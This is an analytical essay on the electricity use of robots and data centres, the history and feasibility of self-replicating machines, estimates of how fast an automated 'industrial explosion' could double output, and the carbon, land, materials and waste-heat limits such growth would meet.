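An industrial robot is usually a programmable arm that welds, lifts or assembles. Factories had a record 5 million in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. The IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) adds that factories installed more than 600,000 during the year. The stock grew by about 410,000, so about 190,000 older robots must have gone out of service. At 9 per cent growth a year, the number of robots doubles in about eight years. The IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that China has about 2 million industrial robots and installs 54 per cent of the new ones.

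Humanoid robots are multiplying faster from a tiny base, but there is no agreed count. Counterpoint Research put world shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). A Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). The two research firms expect between 50,000 and 60,000 shipments for the whole year. If 60,000 humanoids each drew 500 watts around the clock, they would need 30 megawatts, less than a third of what a 100-megawatt data centre draws.

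Nobody meters all the industrial robots, so their electricity use has to be estimated from a typical robot, and the result depends heavily on which robot is chosen. RoboDK's *Saving Money on Robot Energy Costs*, a software company's blog post, cites a study that assumed 3 kilowatts for 20 hours a day. *Energy Optimization of Robotic Cells* (2018) reports that six robots on a production line at the carmaker Škoda used 500 kilojoules in each 56-second cycle. That is about 1.5 kilowatts each. Light arms designed to work beside people draw about 0.3 kilowatts, according to *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026).

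| Assumption for all 5 million robots | Average power | Electricity per year | Compared with data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 kW for 16 hours a day | 1 GW | 9 TWh | 2% |
| 1.5 kW for 16 hours a day | 5 GW | 44 TWh | 9% |
| 3 kW for 20 hours a day | 12.5 GW | 110 TWh | 23% |

The middle row is the most reasonable guess, since most robots are bigger than the light arms and few factories run 20 hours every day. It gives an average of 1,000 watts per robot over the year, or about 0.16 per cent of the world's electricity in total. Better data may come soon, because manufacturers have lacked a common way to measure a robot's energy use and an international specification was due by August 2026, according to the IFR's *ABB Robotics leads global effort to standardize measurement*.

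### Does AI save more than it uses?

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, or 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the electricity it expects all data centres to use in 2030. This estimate comes from a model and depends on companies overcoming obstacles such as poor data and a lack of skilled staff. The IEA separately calculated that faster economic growth caused by AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. The two estimates use different methods, so they can't simply be subtracted, but the extra growth could plausibly cancel the whole saving.

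In 2016 Google's AI company DeepMind reported that its software had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by up to 40 per cent. A later trial in two commercial buildings saved 9 and 13 per cent. The smaller savings are probably a better guide to ordinary offices, which have older equipment and less heat to remove than a data centre.

In transport, the best measurement is of contrails, the ice clouds behind aircraft that trap heat. In 2023, American Airlines pilots used AI forecasts to avoid the air where contrails form, and satellite images of 70 test flights showed 54 per cent less contrail. The flights that changed altitude burned about 2 per cent more fuel. The IEA estimates from modelling that AI could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing power lines by letting them carry more current in cool or windy weather. The benefits are most speculative in materials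 research. In 2023 DeepMind predicted 381,000 new stable crystals, some of which might make better batteries or solar cells, but they won't save energy unless someone can manufacture useful products from them.

None of the trials counted the rebound effect, which is hard to measure in a single building or on a few flights. The IEA has warned that rebound could be large in transport, where people might switch from trains and buses to self-driving cars.

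There is good evidence that AI can save energy in particular places, but nobody has measured whether it saves more than it uses worldwide.

### Strain on particular places

Data centres cluster together because they need fast connections, skilled staff and cheap land. Their equipment is also becoming much denser, and by 2027 a rack of servers the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Steelworks also use a lot of electricity, but dozens of new ones rarely open in the same region within five years.

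According to IIR's *World Energy Outlook 2025*, data centres account for less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) says they will probably account for about half of the growth in demand in the United States this decade, and that the government has pushed to keep old coal plants open to supply them. They already use about a quarter of the electricity in Virginia and about a fifth in Ireland. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres would need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers won't build them all, but the grid company still has to decide which power lines to build, and its other customers may pay for lines that nobody needs.

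Water use can be a serious local problem even where the yearly total is modest, because data centres need the most water on the hottest days, when other users do too. Researchers have estimated that the water company in Loudoun County, Virginia, might be unable to meet demand on some of those days. During Taiwan's 2021 drought, the government cut off irrigation to many farms while chip plants kept running.

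### Why the growth rate cannot simply continue

The IEA tracks 93 large AI data centres by satellite. Their capacity rose tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, and will be about 50 gigawatts when the sites are finished. If it instead kept rising tenfold every two years, it would reach 17 terawatts in September 2032, nearly as much power as humanity now uses from all sources.

Money would run out too. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected them to invest 75 per cent more in 2026. If their investment kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $108 trillion in 2035, nearly as much as the whole world now produces in a year. The companies already need outside investors to pay for their data centres, and those investors will want profits.

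Growth in electricity use can also speed up without much warning. Between 2010 and 2018, the amount of computing in data centres rose more than sixfold while their electricity use rose by only about 6 per cent, according to a 2020 study by Eric Masanet and colleagues. Companies had moved their work from small, wasteful server rooms to large, efficient ones. A forecast based on that trend would have missed the present boom.

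For now, shortages of memory chips, transformers and gas turbines are slowing construction, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Manufacturers can end such shortages by building more factories, but this takes workers, permits and several years. A machine economy would still need the factories but could build them without waiting for human workers.

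## Could machines reproduce themselves, and how fast could their numbers grow?

Today, robots multiply only as fast as people build them. In the late 1940s John von Neumann showed that a machine could in principle build a complete copy of itself. The remaining practical questions are which parts machines can make and how long one set of factories would take to build another. Recent estimates for a fully automated economy using existing technology put the doubling time at about four months to a few years. All assume AI that can control robots about as well as people control their own bodies.

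### Von Neumann's design

If a machine copied itself from a blueprint of the whole machine, the blueprint would have to include a drawing of itself, which would include a smaller drawing, and so on forever. Von Neumann solved this problem by using the instructions in two ways. In his machine, a constructor builds whatever the instructions describe, a copier duplicates the instructions without interpreting them, and a controller switches the other two on and off. The instructions describe these three units but not themselves.

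*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, describes the steps. The controller starts the copier, which makes a second set of instructions. Then it starts the constructor, which follows the instructions to build a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the second set of instructions goes into the new machine, which can then reproduce itself. Living cells also use their instructions in two ways, copying their DNA when they divide and reading it to make proteins. Von Neumann worked out the logic before anyone knew the structure of DNA, though his full account appeared only after his death, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966).

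The university notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explain that von Neumann considered self-copying alone trivial because crystals do it too. He wanted machines that could evolve. His constructor can build anything its instructions describe, so if someone changes the instructions, the next generation inherits the change. For example, if the instructions also describe a tractor, every new machine comes with a tractor.

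The design assumes a stockroom of ready-made parts, and the difficulty of reproduction depends on what those parts are. The machine only has to plug them together if they are nearly finished robots, but the job is hopelessly complicated if they are atoms. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, quotes von Neumann's advice to use common sense and choose parts "neither too large nor too small". A robot species would have no stockroom, so it would have to make its parts from rock.

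### A factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, NASA brought a team to the University of Santa Clara for ten weeks to study how machines might reproduce themselves. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) published the result, which includes a plan for a factory on the Moon that would build more factories. Rockets would deliver a 100-ton "seed" containing mining robots, chemical plant, workshops and a computer. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the team chose that weight partly because it thought NASA would be able to launch that much. The team also considered letting people on Earth control the machines remotely, or letting a crew live in the factory and help.

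The seed factory would copy itself in a year. The team calculated that this would take about 4,000 tonnes of lunar soil, or 40 tonnes for every tonne of new factory. About 4.4 tonnes of mining robots could dig and haul it all if each round trip took eight hours, including time for repairs and other work. If every copy also copied itself each year, there would be 1,024 factories after ten years, together weighing about 100,000 tonnes.

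The plan depends on closure, which is the share of its own parts that a system can make. *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets a strict standard for full closure, requiring a factory to make all its components and every tool it uses to make them. The factory must also produce its own power and hold its own instructions. Freitas (1981) examined whether the lunar factory could get enough of each material, because even if the soil contained the right elements, the factory might extract one of them too slowly. The team argued that a small set of machines could plausibly make all the parts. To prove it, they would have had to list every screw, washer and spring in the factory, which they couldn't do in the one summer they had.

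A small gap in closure can turn exponential growth into linear growth. Suppose the lunar factory could make 96 per cent of its own weight, and the remaining 4 tons, mostly computer chips, came from Earth. The first copy would need only 4 tons from Earth, but going from 512 factories to 1,024 in the tenth year would require 2,048 tons. If rockets could bring only 4 tons a year, the Moon would gain just one factory a year. Later engineers therefore proposed starting with cruder machines that can't fully copy themselves and closing the gap in stages. They estimated that about 12 tonnes of equipment, landed over some 20 years, might be enough.

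### What machines can copy today

Nobody has built a machine that reproduces itself from raw materials. One of the closest examples is RepRap, a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer started developing at the University of Bath in 2005. It can print roughly half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts, but it cannot make its motors or electronics, and a person has to assemble it.

In 2005 researchers at Cornell University built a small tower of robotic cubes that assembled an identical tower in two and a half minutes. But the researchers supplied the cubes, and each one already contained a motor and a computer chip, so the parts were much too large by von Neumann's standard. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to assemble other robots since the early 2000s, sometimes for weeks without anyone on the factory floor. Those robots also depend on people who work for the suppliers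 of steel, bearings and chips.

The world economy has almost complete closure, because somewhere in it there is a factory for every machine it uses. As Butler said, special machines breed each part. The only thing the economy needs but can't manufacture is workers. If robots and AI could do the workers' jobs, the whole industrial system would become a replicator, and it wouldn't have to fit within 100 tons.

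### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group describes as a rough note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how fast this larger replicator might grow. They expect AI to master office and research work before physical work, because office and research work offers more records to learn from and has fewer real-world complications. They expect physical production to then speed up in three stages.

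The process starts with AI directing human workers. A warehouse worker might wear a phone so that an AI can watch the job through its camera and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar think the average worker could become about twice as productive and the average firm about three times, and that former office workers could double the number of people in manual jobs. Multiplying these gives roughly ten times today's output.

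That seems too high, because the best workers often work at the best firms, so the estimate partly counts the same advantage twice. Ten times as much effective labour would also need many more machines and materials. Binder cites data showing that a plant near the top of its industry gets only about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than an average one. He attributes about a third of the spread between plants to management, research, computing and education, which AI might improve. Whatever its size, this gain would happen only once, because people can work only so efficiently.

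Growth starts to feed on itself in the next stage, when robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would first double in about a year, though they suggest "a few years" at the end of their appendix. Over six years, the number of robots would grow 64-fold if it doubled every year, but only fourfold if it doubled every three years. In their final stage, very small machines build things with atomic precision, which might allow much faster growth.

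### Payback time and doubling time

Their preferred estimate of a year starts with American factories. The note says that US manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital, but both figures should be in trillions. Official data that Opportimes (2026) reproduces give $2,650 billion for value added, which is output minus purchased inputs, and CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* gives $5,464 billion for the buildings and equipment. Value added has since risen to an annual rate of $3,168 billion, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry* (2026). The mistake doesn't affect the result, which depends only on the ratio:

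payback time = 5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Davidson and Hadshar treat this as the doubling time. It would be if the factories set aside everything they made for two years and then switched it all on at once. But a machine that comes off the line in January can be making other machines in February. With continuous reinvestment, the stock grows at a rate of 2.6 ÷ 5.4, or about 0.48 a year, which gives:

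doubling time = 0.69 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 1.4 years

Compounding therefore shortens the doubling time by almost a third. But if 8 per cent of the buildings and equipment wear out each year, the growth rate falls to 0.40 a year and the doubling time rises to about 1.7 years.

They also adjust for labour, which makes up about half the cost of producing capital. They expect robots to cost less than people, and they think running factories day and night would more than offset the robots' cost. Better management by AI could cut the time by a further factor of two to four. Those adjustments are guesses. The larger problem is that factories can't expand without more power stations, mines and railways, which take a lot of capital for each dollar of output.

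The note's other method starts with a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours at twice the speed would do $240,000 worth of work, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But the robot needs a factory to work in, and its price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. When Davidson and Hadshar add the cost of building new factories quickly, their estimate rises to one or two years. Removing the cost of human thinking lowers it to about one year.

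### Fruit flies and rats as speed limits

Production methods would probably improve as the robots multiplied. From learning curves in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before robots became cheap enough for the growth rate to double. Suppose it takes three doublings. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three six months each, the next three three months each, and so on. The total is:

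3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 6 years

The number of robots would therefore become infinite after six years, the same impossible result that Kremer's equation gives for people. Growth must stop accelerating at some point, and Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the maximum speed. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days. Rats, which are stronger and more capable, take about six weeks in good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

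Animals such as rats show that it is physically possible for complicated, mobile things to reproduce that fast. They are weaker evidence that engineers could build robots that do so, because a rat only has to grow its own body, using food that other organisms have already made, while a robot species would also have to reproduce smelters, chip plants and power lines.

### Binder's input-output method

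Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, accounts for the power stations and railways by counting the whole supply chain. He uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. To make the tables, the American government asks businesses what they buy and from which industries, then combines the answers for about 400 industries. For example, the entry for aluminium smelting shows how much electricity, ore and machinery smelters buy for each dollar of metal. Other tables give each industry's buildings and equipment, and how fast they wear out. In 1945 Leontief used such tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

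If an economy reinvests everything, its output has three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists every industry's yearly output. Ax is the part that other industries use up as materials and power, and Dx replaces worn-out capital. K gives the capital that each industry needs per unit of output, so gKx is the new capital that lets every industry grow at rate g.

The equation has a solution at one mix of output, where every industry can grow by the same percentage forever. At most other mixes it has none, because the economy would have too much cement, say, and too few motors. The shared growth rate is an eigenvalue, called the Von Neumann growth rate, and it is the fastest the economy can sustain.

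Suppose, for example, that an economy makes a single product, and that each dollar of yearly output requires a dollar's worth of machinery, uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents' worth of the machinery. That leaves 40 cents to add to the machinery, so the economy grows at a continuous rate of 40% a year and doubles in about 21 months.

Binder used the American tables for 2017 and replaced all workers with robots and computers, but otherwise kept production methods the same. In this table, the emergency level is the output that factories could sustain in a national emergency.

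| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal factory use, free labour | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Normal factory use, robots and computers at estimated cost | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Emergency level | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Emergency level, costlier mining and construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Factories run every hour of the week, same mining costs and delays | 0.95 | 9 months |
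| Emergency level, same costs and delays, part of output consumed | 0.32 | 26 months |
| Every hour of the week, same costs and delays, part of output consumed | 0.57 | 15 months |

Most factories stand idle for much of the week, and a plant that runs twice as long makes twice as much from the same buildings. Binder expects a robot economy to operate between the emergency level and the theoretical maximum, since furnaces and cutting tools would still need maintenance.

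In the rows with costlier mining, mines and wells need twice as much capital, to allow for poorer ores and some replacement of fossil fuels. A complete switch to solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would slow growth more, with a doubling time closer to two years. Growth may be slower still with solar, because Binder's version includes only four hours of battery storage, which he accepts is too little for a reliable grid.

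Construction delays reduce growth more in a fast-growing economy. If an economy would grow at 0.8 a year with new machines starting work immediately, a six-month delay would cut that to about 0.59. If the machines were productive enough for growth of 5 a year, the same delay would cut it to about 1.9. Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six for buildings. A factory that takes a year to build has an average delay of about six months, because builders use the materials gradually. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so Binder's six-month figure is reasonable for a good builder but not for a typical one.

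Consumption has the largest effect. In the last two rows, people consume between 40 and 46 per cent of what could have gone into growth, and the doubling time rises by more than half. We cannot calculate from engineering how much the owners of a machine economy would choose to consume.

Tables for other rich countries give similar results, so the estimate isn't peculiar to America. But it relies on recipes from 2017 still working in an economy many times larger.

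### Several years to get started

Today's economy is badly suited to rapid growth because it makes too many restaurant meals and too few machine tools. In a separate model, Binder calculated the fastest route from today's mix of industries to the fast-growing one while keeping consumption at its present level. He measured progress by energy production, because every industry needs energy and its production is slow to expand. With half of output reinvested and half-year construction delays, energy production takes 4.3 years to double for the first time and another 2.3 years to double again.

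The number of robots would reach about 20 million after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. That would be a very large increase, since research firms expect manufacturers to ship at most about 60,000 humanoids this year, but carmakers already build tens of millions of similarly complicated machines a year.

Even a small investment would eventually have the same effect, because growth in the automated part of the economy would compound. Total output would double in about five years if investors put 13 per cent of national output into that part each year, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1 per cent.

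Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and building workers early in the boom, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheap. More people might work in factories for a while. His model calculates the best possible route, as if a planner knew exactly what every industry would need. Real investors would build some of the wrong factories, so four years is probably optimistic for the first doubling, even with the technology ready.

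### Old steel mills and disposable solar panels

Growth could also be faster than the table suggests, because production methods designed for human workers don't suit robots. An automated mining company needs no offices, payroll department or cabs on its lorries. Machines built to last 30 years make little sense in an economy that doubles every year, which would grow a billionfold before they wore out. Cheap machines that last a few years would let the economy grow faster.

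Robot factories might also do better with some older methods. Over seven decades, American factories have replaced workers with expensive equipment, and the Von Neumann growth rate has fallen by more than half since 1947. When robot labour is almost free, an old-fashioned steel mill with many workers and few machines becomes attractive again. Binder combined these changes and estimated a doubling time of four to eight months without any new technology. He is most confident about removing offices and other things that only people need. The figures for older methods are less reliable, because most products have changed too much since 1947 for a fair comparison.

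To find out how far new technology could go, he turned to energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy needed to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it pays back in ten days. Since the panels have to supply the energy for new panels, this sets a limit:

growth rate ≤ 1 ÷ energy payback time

In Binder's tables, solar power at present costs takes about 1.6 years to pay for itself, counting its whole supply chain. An economy that relied on it could not double in less than about 13 months, no matter how good its robots were.

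Most of the material in a solar panel is there to help it survive decades of weather. Binder therefore designed a very thin panel that lasts one year, using a light-absorbing material called perovskite that manufacturers don't yet produce on a large scale. With storage for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system takes about ten days to generate the energy used to build it, which would allow a doubling time of about a week. Building the panel factories also takes energy, and in a fast-growing economy the factories have had little time to make up for it. This raises the minimum doubling time to 13 days, and construction and processing delays raise it to 16. Across several designs, with up to twelve days of transport at each step, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

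That is close to the range for fruit flies and rats, but it reflects only the limit set by energy. Robots and computer chips need much longer supply chains than solar panels do, and Binder thinks they might well hold growth back more. His calculation makes it hard to argue that energy payback would keep doubling times above a year, but it doesn't show that a whole economy could double in a month.

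### Chips and stubborn tasks

Some readers of Binder's work think chip factories would be the bottleneck. These factories are among the most complicated buildings ever made, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Binder replied that chip plants are a small share of all capital, so an economy could allow for their long construction times by starting more of them earlier. He added that he hadn't studied the matter in detail and that the tables might hide a bottleneck inside a broader industry. That is a real weakness, because you can't tell from a dollar figure for electronics whether anyone could make twice as many of one particular machine.

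How much computing each robot needs is just as uncertain. Binder assumes a thousand trillion calculations per second can match a human brain. On that basis, $425,000 worth of data centre replaces about 130 workers, at roughly $3,300 each. But the estimate he relies on has a plausible range spanning a factor of 10,000. If matching a brain takes 100 times as much computing, the cost is about $330,000 per worker, or nearly five years of the $70,000 wage in his model. Servers wear out or become outdated in about that time, so AI workers would hardly be cheaper than people.

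Binder says that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but in his own earlier calculation it lengthened the doubling time at normal factory use from 15 months to just over two years. Still, the cost of a given level of AI ability is falling quickly, so expensive computing might only delay rapid growth.

AI may never be able to do certain tasks. Binder answers that if people still have to do one task in 20, everyone who used to do the other 19 can move to that one, and production can grow 20-fold, or between four and five doublings, before it runs short of workers. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that people can learn the remaining task and are willing to do it. If that task were maintaining chip-printing machines, most former shop assistants would be of little help. And if people still had to do one task in four, production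 could grow only fourfold.

### Customers and permits

An economy that doubled every year probably wouldn't run out of customers for several doublings, despite the common objection that nobody wants a new car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. And in an economy growing at its maximum rate, most of the output is machines that other machines use.

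After that, growth continues only if the owners want more factories for some other reason, such as military strength. Lack of demand could therefore stop the growth, but only if the people in charge decided they had enough.

Laws could also prevent it. The summary of Forethought's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, says annual doubling is possible even under heavy regulation. His figures reflect the rules that American factories followed in 2017, but six months is far too short for projects that need difficult permits, such as new copper mines. In the imaginary economy that would otherwise grow at 0.8 a year, a five-year delay on everything would cut growth to 0.24 a year, so the economy would take almost three years to double. That is still many times faster than the world economy grows now. A ban could stop growth altogether, though Binder expects rivalry between countries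 to make one hard to keep.

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but thinks they "say very little about its likelihood". This seems right, because the tables can't show whether governments and owners will allow what factories could do.

### Economists' smaller forecasts

Most economists expect much less from AI. Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize for economics, estimated that year that AI would add about 1 per cent to American output over a decade. Binder objects that this result comes from assuming AI would stay about as capable as it was in 2023. Acemoglu was asking how much money existing AI could save on tasks it could already do, while Binder asks what happens when machines can do all the work of production. Each could be right about his own question, and they disagree mainly about whether full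 automation will happen.

They also measure different things. Acemoglu's figure measures gross domestic product, which adds up goods at their prices, while Binder counts physical output. If robots made machines a thousand times cheaper, a huge increase in the number of machines might add little to GDP. The economist Phil Trammell made a related point when he told Epoch AI, a research group, that real GDP "is not a quantity". Physical output is the better measure for environmental limits, because a smelter uses the same amount of ore and power whatever its price.

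### AI that can run robots

Every fast estimate depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to AGI and that his attempts to automate his own job had failed. He argues that capable robots will follow soon after AGI arrives, because doing every remote job would include designing machines and controlling equipment in real time, which takes most of the skills a robot needs.

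He also argues that the hardware is nearly good enough. Since the late 1940s, people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material, and surgeons now operate through robots. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch. These examples show that an intelligent operator can do a lot with a simple hand. They are weaker evidence about cost and reliability, because remote-controlled machines have mostly been used where a person couldn't safely be present, or couldn't be present at all, and where slow, expensive work was acceptable. Binder's robot, by contrast, costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock.

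If AI learned to do all office work but robots stayed clumsy or fragile, the economy would stop at Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, in which AI directs human workers. Output might rise considerably, but it could not keep doubling every year, because the number of human workers would still limit how many new factories could run.

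## What would a fast-growing machine economy do to the planet?

A machine economy that doubled every year would damage the Earth in a fairly predictable order. If the machines burned fossil fuel, carbon dioxide would be the first problem, reaching dangerous levels in about five years. Mines and solar fields would then take land from farms and wildlife. Heat from the machines would become a problem last, but it would do so even if they ran on clean fusion power.

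The dates below assume that all the world's energy use, now about 20 terawatts, doubles each year. A real machine economy would start as a small part of that total. If it started at 1 per cent, each date would come six or seven years later.

### Carbon dioxide

Fossil fuel is tempting because it allows faster growth. In a version of Binder's model without offices and other things that only human workers need, the economy could double in about 7 months with today's mix of fuels, but would take 17 months on electricity from present-day solar panels. Until someone mass-produced Binder's thin, short-lived panels, owners racing one another would have a reason to burn coal and gas.

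Coal would last long enough for a fast-growing machine economy to do great harm to the planet. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the world's coal resources at 578,000 exajoules, enough to supply all of humanity's energy for about 900 years at today's rate. If energy use doubled every year, the coal would last about nine years.

To go from today's 426 parts per million of carbon dioxide to 560, twice the level before industry, the air would have to gain about 1,050 billion tonnes. With oceans and plants absorbing half of what people emit, emissions would have to total about 2,100 billion tonnes. If fossil emissions doubled every year from today's 38.2 billion tonnes, the total after t years would be:

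38.2 ÷ 0.69 × (2^t − 1) billion tonnes

This reaches 2,100 billion after 5.3 years, compared with 55 years at today's rate. The oceans probably couldn't absorb half of such a sudden rise. If neither the oceans nor plants absorbed any of it, the time would fall to 4.3 years.

Burning coal warms the planet far more through the carbon dioxide it releases than through the heat of the fire. A tonne of coal gives off about 28 gigajoules as it burns. The resulting carbon dioxide traps heat at roughly 2,000 watts, so in less than half a year it has trapped more heat than the fire released, and much of the gas stays in the air for centuries.

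Clean electricity would not remove all the emissions. Making cement releases about 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from limestone, whatever heats the kiln. An economy that used ten times as much of the same cement would release 16 billion tonnes a year from limestone, about 40 per cent of today's total fossil carbon dioxide emissions.

### Land for solar power

Binder's thin panel is a plastic film that robots would roll out over the ground and staple down. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The film would turn a quarter of that into electricity and lose a fifth of the electricity to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts per square metre.

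At that rate, the 20 terawatts humanity uses now would require about 500,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain. A petawatt, 50 times as much power, would require 25 million square kilometres, about the area of North America and a sixth of the world's land. Covering all the land would yield 6 petawatts. Today's solar farms need about four times as much land for the same power, so a petawatt from them would take two-thirds of the world's land. Storing power for the night adds about a third to the area, because batteries lose some of the energy they store.

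Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* puts the sunlight that wild land plants capture at about 120 terawatts. A petawatt of solar power would be about eight times that.

Deserts cover about a third of the land, which is more than enough room for a petawatt of solar power. But long power lines take a lot of metal. Binder's system, including storage, takes about 4 days to produce the energy used to build it if the panels are next to the factory, 10 days if they are 1,000 kilometres away, and 28 days if they are 3,000 kilometres away. Owners who wanted the fastest growth would therefore prefer land close to their factories, even if it was forest or farmland. They could instead build the factories in the desert, which would be much better for wildlife.

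### Materials for solar power

The table shows how many million tonnes of each element Binder's solar power system would need at four sizes. The last column gives the power at which today's reserves would run out, calculated from his figures.

| Element | 18 terawatts | 100 terawatts | 1 petawatt | 6 petawatts (all land) | Reserves | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | 0.19 at most | 60 terawatts |
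| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 terawatts |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | 480 terawatts |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 terawatts |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 terawatts |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 60.6 | 361 | 95 | 1,600 terawatts |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 terawatts |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 125 | 240 | never |

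Caesium and iodine run short first, at three or four times humanity's present power use. Both shortages look solvable. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it costs more, and engineers could probably design a light-absorbing layer without caesium. Tin and nickel run short next, at around 500 terawatts.

Binder thinks copper would become a limit only once panels covered most of the land, but that is true only if miners can find and extract all of the 5 to 6 billion tonnes in the broadest estimates. The 1.5 billion tonnes of resources he lists would run out at about 1.7 petawatts. Other uses need far more copper than solar power does. Solar power for today's economy would take about 16 million tonnes, roughly a fiftieth of the copper already in use, so a shortage would limit the machines themselves long before it limited their power supply.

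Waste may be a harder problem than scarcity, because each panel lasts only a year. If recyclers recovered 95 per cent of the copper, a one-petawatt system would still need about 44 million tonnes of new copper annually, nearly twice what the world mines now. It would also produce about 1.7 billion tonnes of plastic waste a year, roughly four times today's plastic production. The light-absorbing layers would contain about 60 million tonnes of lead per petawatt, in film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick spread over an area the size of a continent. Binder's design minimises energy rather than pollution. An owner who cared about soil and rivers would choose a tougher panel and accept slower growth.

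Mining would also scar the land. At today's ore grade, getting the copper for one petawatt would mean digging up about 177 billion tonnes of rock, well over the total amount of material that people now extract from the Earth each year.

### The heat limit

A more efficient machine does more work with each watt, but that watt still ends up as heat, and the Earth has to warm to radiate the extra heat into space.

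To find the forcing from waste heat, divide the power by the Earth's surface area:

20 × 10^12 watts ÷ 5.1 × 10^14 square metres ≈ 0.04 watts per square metre

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air causes a forcing of about 3.9 watts per square metre. On the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate, this eventually warms the Earth by about 3 degrees, so each watt per square metre brings roughly 0.77 degrees. At that rate, all of humanity's waste heat warms the planet by about 0.03 degrees. Total human forcing, mostly from greenhouse gases, is about 75 times as large as the forcing from waste heat.

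A hundredfold rise in energy use would add as much heat as doubling carbon dioxide. The physicist Tom Murphy assumes growth of 2.3 per cent a year, which multiplies energy use by ten each century. A blog post, *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), cites his estimate that at this rate the Earth would give off as much energy as the Sun by 3410. The table compares his rate with yearly doubling, for power that doesn't come from sunlight.

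| Power | Forcing (watts per square metre) | Eventual warming | Time at 2.3% growth | Time at yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 terawatts | 0.04 | 0.03 degrees | today | today |
| 200 terawatts | 0.4 | 0.3 degrees | 101 years | 3.3 years |
| 2,000 terawatts | 3.9 | 3 degrees | 203 years | 6.6 years |
| 10,000 terawatts | 20 | 6 to 15 degrees | 273 years | 9 years |

The last row gives a range because the warming depends on how clouds, water vapour and ice respond. An extra 20 watts per square metre would warm the Earth by about 6 degrees if they didn't change at all, and by about 15 if they amplified the warming as much as they seem to today. We don't know which figure is closer, because humans have never experienced a climate that hot.

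### Why sunlight is different

Solar power adds much less heat than its output suggests. Without the panel, the ground would turn most of the sunlight into heat. The panel turns part of that light into electricity, which becomes heat in a factory. The planet's total heat rises only if the panel reflects less light than the ground did.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar and wind power thermodynamically safe because they redirect heat that was already there, while fossil and nuclear fuels add new heat. That is right about wind, but the heat from solar power depends on where the panels go.

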